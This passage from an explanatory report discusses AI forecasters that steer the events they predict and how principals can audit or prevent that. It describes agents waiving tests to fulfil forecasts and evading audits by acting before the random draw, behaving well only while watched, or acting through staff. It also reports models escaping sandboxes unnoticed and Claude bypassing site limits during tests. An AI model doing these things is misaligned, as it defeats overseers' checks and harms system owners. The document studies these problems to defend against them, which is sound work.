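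Companies that buy forecasting systems can also select for influence when they keep the ones with the best scores. Suppose a company tries out 100 release agents on ten releases each, and every release has a 50% chance of shipping. Ninety-five agents don't affect that chance and report 50%. The other five habitually waive tests, which raises the chance to 95%, and report 95%. Each of these five has about a 99% chance of outscoring all 95 others. If the company keeps the five best scorers, it will probably keep the agents that waive tests, even if none of them waived tests to improve its score. The company would notice their influence only if it had written down a default that includes running every test.

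A ranking can also reward a system for delaying outcomes. FutureWorld's benchmark scores only questions with confirmed outcomes, so a system would score better if it could postpone results that contradicted its forecasts.

### Evolution instead of gradients

Selection can also replace gradient descent entirely. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many variations of a network's parameters and draws the next variations from around the best ones. One trading network was trained this way among simulated retail traders who tend to follow one another, and it learned to manipulate prices in a four-phase cycle. A simpler type of network learned the same pattern, with a best return of 50%.

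The study traces the cycle to how orders move the price, with an effect that grows as the square root of their size. A simple example shows why this helps a manipulator. Suppose an order for n shares moves the price by √n dollars, the effect never fades, and each order trades at the price it causes. Buying 16 shares one at a time raises the price from $100 to $116 and costs $1,736. Selling all 16 in one order lowers the price only to $112 and brings in $1,792, for a profit of $56. If the price moved in proportion to the order's size, the same sale would lower it to $100 and the trader would lose $136.

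Other learning methods can find such strategies too. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) warns that an algorithm rewarded for trading profits may learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it. The study trains such an algorithm on limited data and compares it with a method that uses a model of the market. It shows that learning algorithms can exploit these weaknesses.

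### From historical questions to live use

A forecaster trained only on settled questions is never rewarded for steering, but it isn't taught to avoid steering either. One agent might report what it expects to happen if it does its ordinary work, while another chooses whatever combination of actions and forecast promises the best score. On past releases, both give the same forecasts because neither can change the outcome, so they get the same scores and training has no basis for favouring either one. If they get tools and a live release, the score-seeking agent starts to waive tests. The CoinRun agent described earlier made a similar mistake when it ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there in training.

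A system trained only on historical questions would probably not learn to steer outcomes, because working out how to change events takes effort and can't improve its score when the events have already happened. But the models in FutureWorld began as general-purpose language models, which developers also train to complete tasks with tools. A model that has learned to pursue whatever target a user sets might pursue a forecasting score the same way, including by influencing events.

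The experiments with small learners don't show whether a frontier language model would learn to steer the events it forecasts. One version of Krueger and colleagues' game-playing agent has a single adjustable parameter, and Goldstein's speculators work from tables of expected payoffs. Neither study tested a frontier language model on forecasting an event that it had the tools to change.

A company can create a tendency to steer in a model that had none when the company began using it. Suppose the company logs the release agent's work and fine-tunes the model on the weeks with the best Brier scores. If the agent sometimes waives tests or withholds approvals and also forecasts the result, the weeks when it does so will be overrepresented in the new training data.

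## Counterfactual audits of a forecaster's record

A principal can't tell agent K, which foresaw its releases, from agent S, which pushed them, using only a record of forecasts and outcomes. She also needs to know how events would have gone under the forecaster's default conduct. She can't observe the same release both with and without the agent's influence, but she can choose at random which of the two to observe and estimate the difference over many releases.

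### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied this idea to an *oracle*, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. After the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an *erasure*. In that case nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, its operators shut it down, and only then do they read the answer. The reward is

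R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers earn anything, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, which means that McCarthy's assumption holds in every case that counts.

Suppose, in the bank example, that the chance of a run is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle reports 20%, although the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Once depositors read the forecast, the chance falls to 15.8%, so the forecast is slightly too high, but it is still the correct chance of a run if no forecast had been published.

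Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With one, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6, and for which the network predicted 6, earned 7.8. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, while its error on published ones did not. (A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have fulfilled itself.)

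The design requires a question precise enough for a machine to score, and nobody, including the oracle, may tamper with that machine. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world that the second one has influenced.

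*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, the actual one and one where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are erased only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. The operators can therefore read every answer, but they have no erased forecasts to check and must trust the oracle's model of the unread world.

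### Blocking an agent's actions

Erasing the answer doesn't stop an agent that can waive tests from influencing the outcome, so the manager also has to block its actions. She can do this in five steps.

1. She writes down the default.
2. The agent submits two sealed forecasts, one for the case where its actions are blocked and one for the case where they take effect.
3. A random draw, which the agent can neither predict nor influence, picks one of the two cases.
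4. In a blocked episode, a fixed procedure carries out the default and ignores anything else the agent tries. In an open episode, the agent's actions take effect.
5. After the deadline, she scores the forecast for the blocked case, and only in blocked episodes.

If the draw blocks 5% of episodes, the agent's expected score is 5% of the score it would expect from forecasting the default outcome. The agent can't change that figure by acting in an open episode, so the score gives it no incentive to steer. Dividing each score by 0.05, as in the decision markets of Chen and colleagues, restores the full reward for accuracy. The manager should not score the forecast for the open case, because scoring it would bring back the incentive to steer.

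The block has to replace the agent's conduct with the default, because a manager who switches the agent off will count its ordinary work as influence. She also cannot hand a blocked release to another copy of the same agent with the same tools, for the same reason that rules out a second oracle.

She also has to decide who sees the forecast. If developers read it only in open episodes, the comparison mixes their reaction to it with the effect of the agent's actions. She can separate the two with a second random draw that decides whether each forecast is published. The shipping rates below are invented.

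| | Forecast sealed | Forecast published |
|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | 50% | 56% |
| Actions take effect | 70% | 80% |

The agent's actions alone add 20 points, and publication alone adds 6. Together they add 30, perhaps because an encouraging forecast leads the developers to finish more work for the agent to merge.

### Estimating foreknowledge and influence

The estimate of foreknowledge is the average Brier loss in blocked episodes. This loss would be about 0.0475 for K and 0.25 for S. Since the loss includes entropy, the manager should compare it with the loss from a simple rule on the same questions, such as always reporting the usual shipping rate.

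The estimate of average influence is the share of releases that ship in open episodes minus the share that ship in blocked ones. For S this would be about zero, because S raises the chance of shipping for some releases and lowers it for others, and the effects cancel out. To see the two effects separately, the manager can sort the releases by the agent's two forecasts. The difference will be about +45 points where S forecasts 95% for the open case and 50% for the blocked case, and about −45 points where it forecasts 5% and 50%.

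She must sort the releases only by what was fixed before the draw. If she picked out the open releases where the agent later waived a test, she would have no matching group of blocked ones. Splitting the releases into many small groups and averaging the absolute differences would also mislead her, because chance differences would look like influence. In a group of ten open and ten blocked releases, each with an even chance of shipping, the shares that ship differ by about 18 percentage points on average even if the agent has no influence.

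S could hide its plans by giving the same forecast for both cases, since nobody scores its forecast for the open case. The manager can make this harder by having the agent file its intended actions before the draw and allowing only those. But a week of software work rarely goes as planned, and an agent restricted to the list it filed on Monday will do its ordinary job worse.

### How many questions an audit needs

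Small influences take a great deal of data to detect. Suppose the manager accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting an influence of size d. For events with a probability near 50%, the number of questions she needs in each arm of the experiment is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection (the *power* of the test). The 0.25 is the variance of an even-odds event.

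| Shift to detect | Questions per arm | Time needed with one release a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 98 | 4 years |
| 50% to 60% | 392 | 15 years |
| 50% to 55% | 1,570 | 60 years |

These figures assume that she blocks half the releases, which few companies would tolerate. If she blocks only 50 of 1,000 questions (5%), she has an 80% chance of detecting an influence of 20 points. If she blocked half, she would have the same chance of detecting an influence of 9 points. To have that chance of detecting 5 points while blocking only 5%, she would need about 16,500 questions.

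Measuring foreknowledge can take less data. Fifty blocked questions are more than enough to separate K from S, because their expected losses differ by about seven standard errors. More ordinary forecasters are harder to assess. Suppose an agent always says 70% or 30%, and those are the true chances. Its expected loss is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the manager needs about 165 blocked questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of questions are blocked, the manager has to ask about 3,300 in total.

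All these numbers assume independent outcomes. If the 50 blocked releases come in groups of ten that share a server, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 releases provide only as much information as 18 independent ones. An agent that handles thousands of small tasks a day, such as routine code changes, is therefore much easier to audit than one that handles a weekly release.

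### What blocking costs

Medical risk scores have a similar problem. If a score leads doctors to treat patients and is then updated on those patients' outcomes, it will underestimate the danger to untreated patients, much as the pneumonia model misjudged asthma patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients, the *holdout set*, and updating it on their outcomes alone.

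Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin. Women in the holdout set would get the usual care, without the score, so some who need aspirin might miss out. If the set is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost can grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger has 100 times the total cost, or a tenth of the cost per person.

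Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say it isn't enough to learn from patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors will have left them untreated partly because their scores were low, so these patients don't resemble the rest. A manager who learns from the weeks when the agent left a release alone has the same problem, since the agent may have left it alone because it was already nearly certain to ship.

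Retraining until the score matches the outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score could settle at 30%, which leads to partial treatment and a true risk of 30%. The forecast would then be correct, but it would hide the 50% untreated risk that doctors need to know.

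Withholding a useful score looks unethical, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives spread inaccurate scores over the whole population. That argument works for a company if a blocked release gets the ordinary, careful treatment. It is much weaker if the agent's unusual actions are valuable, for instance because they find faults that the default procedure misses.

### Measuring influence in the field

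Researchers have measured this kind of influence on the internet, where platforms both predict what people will do and shape it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as

the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the person would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference. Distances are never negative, so pushing some people up and others down counts as power instead of cancelling out. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can't gain much accuracy by steering, provided small changes in people's behaviour cause only small changes in the firm's loss.

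Power in this sense is what a firm could do, as distinct from its influence, which is what it did. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that investigators can use the measure to ask whether a platform could cause some change or to quantify the effect of something it has already done. One of its examples is how far a forecasting service could alter traffic by changing its published traffic predictions. An investigator doesn't have to test every possible action, because the effect of any single one is a lower bound on the firm's power.

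*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports such a test on Google and Bing. The question came from a European antitrust case in which the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers built a browser extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds, selected an arrangement at random and then showed the page. It could swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or leave the page unchanged. It also stored the arrangement, so someone who repeated a search saw the same one.

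Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers cleaned the data. Nearly 99% of the clicks were on Google.

| Google's first result | Share of clicks it received |
|---|---|
| Left in first place | 43% |
| Moved to second place | 24% |
| Moved to third place | 16% |

Moving the top result down one place therefore reduced its clicks by 19 percentage points, or about 44%. On pages that naturally had advertisements or shopping boxes, those elements and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

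The experiment also separates influence from foreknowledge as sources of a good record. In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average, so the influence of position would have made almost any ranking look like a successful prediction of what people would click. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than its second or third choice did when the extension moved it there, so Google's ranking also contained knowledge of what people wanted.

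The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The design also assumes that rearranging one search doesn't change how people respond to the next. To make this plausible, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used small changes that test users didn't notice, and dropped the data from each volunteer's first four days, when people were most aware of taking part. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

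For a company auditing its release agent, the most useful feature is that the researchers randomised between Google and the user, without access to Google's systems. A manager can likewise put the block in the software that carries out the agent's commands, where the agent has no control over it.

### Audits without random blocking

When an event happens only once, or an agent's work can't be safely interrupted, investigators have to look for something close to an experiment. Hardt and colleagues suggest using cut-offs in how platforms display content. If two items have almost the same score but only one gets the better position, the difference in their clicks is mostly due to the position. One such estimate found that the better position added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase over the baseline. The release agent offers no such cut-off unless its company has a rule like "the agent may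 approve changes of fewer than 200 lines". Three other methods apply more widely.

**A matched forecaster without tools.** The manager gives a copy of the model the same information but no means of acting, and asks it for the chance of shipping under the default. Her estimate of influence is the share of releases that ship minus the copy's average forecast. If 95% ship and the copy's forecasts average 50%, the estimate is 45 percentage points.

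This works only if the copy has as much information as the agent. Tools provide information as well as influence, since running the tests shows whether the software works. Suppose K can run them and its copy can't, so the copy forecasts 50% every time. When the manager sorts the releases by K's forecasts, 95% of one group shipped and 5% of the other. The copy forecast 50% for both groups, so K looks exactly like S. The copy therefore needs to see all the test results, and the manager should check the copy's calibration on projects that no agent runs.

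The manager can build a **synthetic control**, a weighted average of projects the agent doesn't touch, with weights chosen so that the average matched her project before the agent arrived. Suppose her project shipped on time 60% of the time before the agent took over and 80% afterwards, while the weighted average rose from 60% to 65%. The estimated effect is 15 points. To judge whether chance could explain this, she repeats the calculation for each of the other projects as if the agent had taken it over. If there are 19 others and none has as large a gap, the probability that her project would have the largest gap by luck is about 1 in 20.

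This method needs both a long history and comparison projects that the agent hasn't affected. It also measures everything that changed when the agent took over, including any improvement from its ordinary work. For a single election or bank run, it would produce an estimated probability to compare with one outcome, which provides very little evidence.

A log of the agent's commands shows whether it waived a test or withheld an approval. It doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so the manager still has to estimate how each action affected the release. If the agent notices a fault and does nothing, the log may contain no entry.

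Logs are often too long for people to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that it is common for one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning or both. Such monitors miss some cases, so when AISI used one to look for cheating in its tests, it treated the number of cases found as a lower bound.

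Recent models are also better at evading monitors. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions. The test used a pre-release version without safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. However, waiving a test is a simple action that may look routine in a software company.

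### Agents that anticipate the audit

So far the agent has not tried to deceive the auditor. Now suppose it wants to hide its influence. It can raise any release's chances from 50% to 95% by getting the tests waived, and the manager uses one audit at a time. The table shows the influence each audit would measure, in percentage points, generously assuming that the copy and the comparison projects predict the default perfectly.

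| What the agent does | Blocked episodes | Copy without tools | Synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waives tests whenever it can | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Waives them only in weeks without blocking trials | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Waives them before the draw | 0 | 45 or 0 | 45 |
| Has an engineer waive them in open and blocked episodes alike | 0 | 45 | 45 |

If the manager runs blocking trials for only one month a year, the agent can recognise the audit and behave well for that month. This is a realistic concern, since 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. The manager can address it by giving every release, throughout the year, a small random chance of being blocked.

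The agent must also not learn the result of the draw before it forecasts. Otherwise it can forecast carefully when it sees a block and say anything in the other 95% of cases. Its audited loss would be low, but the forecasts from the open episodes, which the manager relies on, would be worthless.

It matters less if the agent discovers a block after submitting its forecast, provided the block works. If the agent can still influence blocked releases, the score rewards that influence in the episodes the manager uses to measure the default. Suppose the agent can raise a blocked release's chance of shipping from 50% to 80%, perhaps by discouraging developers from reporting faults, and it forecasts 80%. Its expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so it appears to have foreknowledge. Its measured influence also falls, from 45 points to 15, because 80% of blocked releases now ship, compared with 95%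 of open ones.

An agent can evade the audit by acting before the draw. If it waives the tests on Monday morning and the draw is at noon, both arms contain the altered release. The agent honestly forecasts 95% for the blocked case and has an expected loss of 0.0475, the same as K's. Comparing the agent with a copy without tools fails in the same way if the copy sees the project only after the change, which is why the table gives two values. The manager can save a snapshot of the project before the agent learns of the question and restore it in blocked episodes. But an agent that expects a similar question every week can prepare months ahead, for example by planting a weakness to use later. To detect that, she would have to randomise whole projects for long periods, which would leave her with far fewer cases.

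An agent can also act through other people. For example, it can ask an engineer to waive the tests, and blocking the agent's own commands won't stop him. If he waives them in both arms, the audit will show no difference. Blocking the agent's messages as well would help, but it would also interrupt ordinary work, so the fixed procedure has to send the agent's routine messages instead.

Influence can also spread between releases. Suppose the agent moves engineers from a blocked project to an open one, which raises the open project's chance of shipping from 50% to 60% and lowers the blocked project's from 50% to 40%. The audit would measure an influence of 20 points, twice the effect on either project, although the overall shipping rate hasn't changed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could assume that one search barely affects the next, but projects that share staff violate that assumption badly.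 The manager should instead randomise groups of projects that share no staff with each other, which again reduces the sample size.

The copy and the synthetic control do well in the table because they don't depend on the block. But an agent can keep information from its copy, for instance by omitting test results from the shared notes, which makes influence and private knowledge look alike. It can also harm the comparison projects. Logs would show any tests the agent waived itself, whatever the week, but in the last case they would show only a message to the engineer. Using several audits together is therefore worthwhile. If an agent gets around the block by acting early, the log records the action and the project's outcome differs from the synthetic control.

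### Why asking the agent is not enough

Asking the agent what would have happened under its default conduct would be much easier, but nobody can check the answer in an open episode.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI to report its beliefs about facts that its developers can't observe. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the agent considers most probable. Developers can reward only answers that look correct to them, so an agent might learn to be honest, or it might become an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge to be true.

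In one example, developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce an evaluation simulator. This second result applies to training methods that have no preference between agents that perform equally well. A method that used evidence from inside the model might be able to tell such agents apart.

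In the release example, an agent could therefore learn to admit every test it waived, because the log would expose a lie, but deny noticing the fault it left unrepaired. Checking a hundred of its admissions would give an auditor no evidence about whether the denial was true. The theorems concern questions of plain fact, such as whether the agent noticed the fault. It is harder still to determine how the release would have gone without the agent, because even a perfect log doesn't contain the answer.

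Blocked episodes partly avoid this problem. The agent forecasts what would happen under a block before it learns whether there will be one, and the manager then sees the true outcome in a random sample of cases. Because the cases she can check are of the same kind as those she can't, the agent has to give its real estimate in all of them to score well. An interview after the event involves no random draw, so she can't check the answers this way. She also can't count on reading the agent's reasoning instead. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and that the latest models can solve much harder problems without writing down their working.

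## Keeping the forecaster apart from the actor

Audits estimate a forecaster's influence after it has had the chance to exert some. A principal can also try to prevent that influence by keeping the forecast, the forecaster or its reward separate from whatever affects the event. The table shows which routes of influence each kind of separation closes when it works as intended.

| Separation | People who read the forecast | The manager's decision | The forecaster's own actions |
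|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast sealed until the event is over | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Read-only or archived access | Open | Open | Closed |
| Questions about events out of reach | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Separate systems for forecasting and acting | Open | Open | Closed |

A company can also prevent rewards from passing between the forecaster and whoever runs the project. The forecaster would still have the same ways to influence the project, but one less reason to use them.

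### Sealed forecasts

If nobody opens the release agent's Monday forecast until Saturday, neither the developers nor the manager can react to it. But the agent knows what it reported, so it still has a stake in the outcome.

Sealing the forecast also removes most of the reason to ask for it. Suppose the manager can pay $10,000 on Tuesday to book a launch event, which will bring in $20,000 if the release ships on time and nothing if it slips. Her agent is as well informed as agent K, whose releases have either a 95% or a 5% chance of shipping on time. Without the forecast, she breaks even on average whether or not she books. With it, she books only for the releases at 95% and makes $9,000 on each, so sealing it loses her an average of $4,500 per release.

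She can keep much of this value by choosing who sees the forecast. Booking a venue doesn't change the software, so the events team can use the forecast as safely as McCarthy's client could use the weatherman's, provided the developers don't hear of it. She can also open the forecast on Thursday evening, once the developers have stopped changing the code, which is too late to book a venue but early enough to arrange Friday's support staff. Sealing the forecast completely suits a trial period, when a company wants to know how well a system forecasts before relying on it.

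### Access limits

Xu and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends mainly on the range of actions a system can take. The least agentic forecaster can only output a forecast. Retrieving documents mostly gives a forecaster information, but delegating work can give it influence, because another agent may have tools that the forecaster lacks.

For the release, the manager could give a forecaster a copy of the project as it stood on Monday morning, on a machine with no connection to the real project. The forecaster can run every test there without merging or waiving anything in the real project. But the copy goes out of date. If a supplier withdraws a licence on Tuesday, the forecaster will not know. Making a fresh copy every morning shortens the delay.

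Archived web pages work the same way. They also let developers test a forecaster on past events, which nobody can now influence, but the forecaster may have access to the answer. Xu and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In *feature leakage*, the material supplied to the forecaster contains information from after the forecast date. In *parametric leakage*, the model's training data includes the outcome. Questions about the future avoid both problems, but a forecaster with tools may be able to affect the events it is forecasting.

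Live evaluations such as FutureWorld and Prediction Arena limit influence mostly by offering few tools. Some evaluations are less clear about their limits. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps in disclosure, including missing information about the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Without that information, a reader can't tell what the agent could act on.

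### Limits that did not hold

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts unintended actions by the company's AI model Claude into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

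Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), adds that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. According to the same report, Anthropic does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

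The episode matters for AI forecasters because many need web access to gather information, and the same kind of access let Claude submit forms and run commands on other people's systems. None of the four categories involves forecasting, and Anthropic does not suggest that Claude was trying to make a prediction come true.

Limits can also fail through human error. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

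An archive on a disconnected machine is therefore safer than a live connection with rules about its use, but somebody has to check that the machine is disconnected. The archive also makes forecasts less accurate. A forecaster asked what will happen by tomorrow evening needs today's news, so a person or a separate program has to collect it. An evaluator could instead let the agent use live websites and intercept only the final step, such as the click that submits a form. That works only if the evaluator can recognise every request that changes something.

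### Questions about events out of reach

The manager could test the agent on events that neither it nor its readers can affect, such as the temperature in Dallas or another company's release. This rules out all three routes.

However, she then learns little about forecasts of her own releases. Agent K foresaw its releases by reading their code, and it can't read another company's code, so it might do no better than agent S on outside questions. An agent that does well on outside questions has shown general forecasting skill, but it may still steer the releases it runs.

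Whether the agent can influence an event also depends on its tools. An agent that can only edit code can't affect a supplier's delivery date, but one that can send email might persuade the supplier to hurry. The manager has to review her questions whenever the agent gets a new tool. As the agent takes over more of the company's business, fewer questions about that business remain suitable.

### Separate systems for forecasting and acting

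The company could have one system, the *actor*, handle the release and a second system, the *forecaster*, predict it. The forecaster can't merge code or waive tests. The actor gets no forecasting score, so it doesn't gain by making the release predictable. If the actor waives a test because the manager wants speed, the forecaster can treat the waiver as one more fact about the project. An accurate forecast then shows foreknowledge, since the forecaster did nothing to cause the waiver.

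Separating the forecaster from the actor can make forecasts less accurate, because the actor knows most about the release. Suppose that half the releases have a 95% chance of shipping and half have a 5% chance, and only the actor can tell which are which. The forecaster sees a signal that identifies the right group 80% of the time. If the signal indicates the 95% group, the chance of shipping is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%, and if it indicates the 5% group, the chance is 23%. The forecaster's expected Brier loss is about 0.177, compared with 0.0475 for the actor and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The forecaster therefore misses nearly two-thirds of the improvement the actor could have made over always saying 50%.

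Passing the actor's information to the forecaster can recover this loss, but an actor that writes its own summary can slant it. For example, an actor that wants two more engineers has a reason to make the forecast gloomy. It is better for the manager to send the raw test results automatically. These results still don't reveal the actor's plans, so the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each possible plan.

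The developers and the manager still see the forecast, so the forecaster keeps the same incentives as any Brier-scored forecaster to exaggerate, or to misdescribe a plan that nobody will try.

A shared reward would undo much of the separation. Suppose a team bonus gives the actor 10% of the forecaster's Brier score. If the forecaster puts the chance of an on-time release at 5%, the actor earns 0.09 points more if the release slips than if it ships on time. That reward is small, but the actor may lose nothing by withholding an approval. Likewise, a forecaster that earns part of the actor's bonus for shipping has a reason to publish whatever number will get the release more help.

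Developers can also reward the actor for the forecaster's accuracy without giving it a bonus, by fine-tuning the actor on data from the weeks with the most accurate forecasts or by keeping the forecaster-actor pair with the best forecasting record.

### Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

Another approach lets the best-informed system make the forecast but changes its training so that certain effects of its actions earn no reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs are. The aim is an agent with no incentive to use the delicate part as a means to its ends.

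Let Z be the delicate part, a be the action under evaluation, and ā be a default action. An ordinary objective counts all the reward that follows from a. A *path-specific objective* counts the reward that would follow if the agent took a but Z developed as it would have under ā. The agent can't raise this objective by changing Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained to maximise it has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

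In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the objective is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes their new position as given and goes the short way.

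The manager could apply the idea by treating the release's outcome as delicate for the forecasting score only. The agent would earn Brier points based on whether the release would have shipped under the default, and a separate reward for its work on the actual release. The agent could not then improve its forecasting score by waiving tests, so it would score best by reporting the probability of shipping under the default. If the manager waives the tests for her own reasons, that becomes part of the default and the forecast should reflect it.

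This requires an estimate of what Z would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z normally develops, or assuming that Z stays the same. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns. Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects, because one part of the world would have to respond to the agent's action while another developed as if the agent had acted differently. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions. The manager who treats the whole outcome as delicate has an easier task, because she can observe the default outcome in the blocked episodes, which are a random sample of cases.

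A system with no incentive to influence something can still influence it, so Farquhar and colleagues say that the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. They tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating users' interests as the delicate part. When choosing which systems to copy, they scored each one as if its users' interests had developed by default.

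Over 100 runs, users' interests changed less by the end of training than under ordinary selection, and accuracy hardly fell. Moving learners between environments, the remedy Krueger and colleagues tried, reduced the change at first but eventually increased it. Interests drifted somewhat even when the site recommended articles at random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Similarly, a release agent with no incentive to steer could delay a release by accident, for example by keeping the test servers busy with its own experiments.

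### Scientist AI

Farquhar and colleagues start with an agent and remove one of its incentives, whereas the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a forecaster that never becomes an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents their design, called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and *affordances*, which are the means to act on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and few affordances.

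In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more formal account of the predictor at the centre of the design. They worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. They would therefore record most text in the training data as acts of communication. If an actor writes "all tests pass", the data would record only that the actor wrote this at a certain time. Whether the tests pass is a separate hypothesis, and the predictor gives it a probability. Direct measurements, proofs and program output count as facts, so the test log would too.

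The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of these records. Its training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, because it learns to answer questions such as how likely a bank run is if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 90%. If the newspaper publishes it and a bank run follows, both facts can enter the data for later training, but they can't change the current predictor.

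This rule forbids a company from choosing a forecaster by its record on live events, as it normally would, because live records can favour predictors that made events easier to predict. The company would have to choose by accuracy on data fixed in advance. The predictor would also have to be trained from scratch instead of built from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments with existing models as an intermediate step.

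They also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose we swap future events that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails in every future coin toss. The forecasts should swap in the same way, since a disinterested forecaster does not prefer any outcome.

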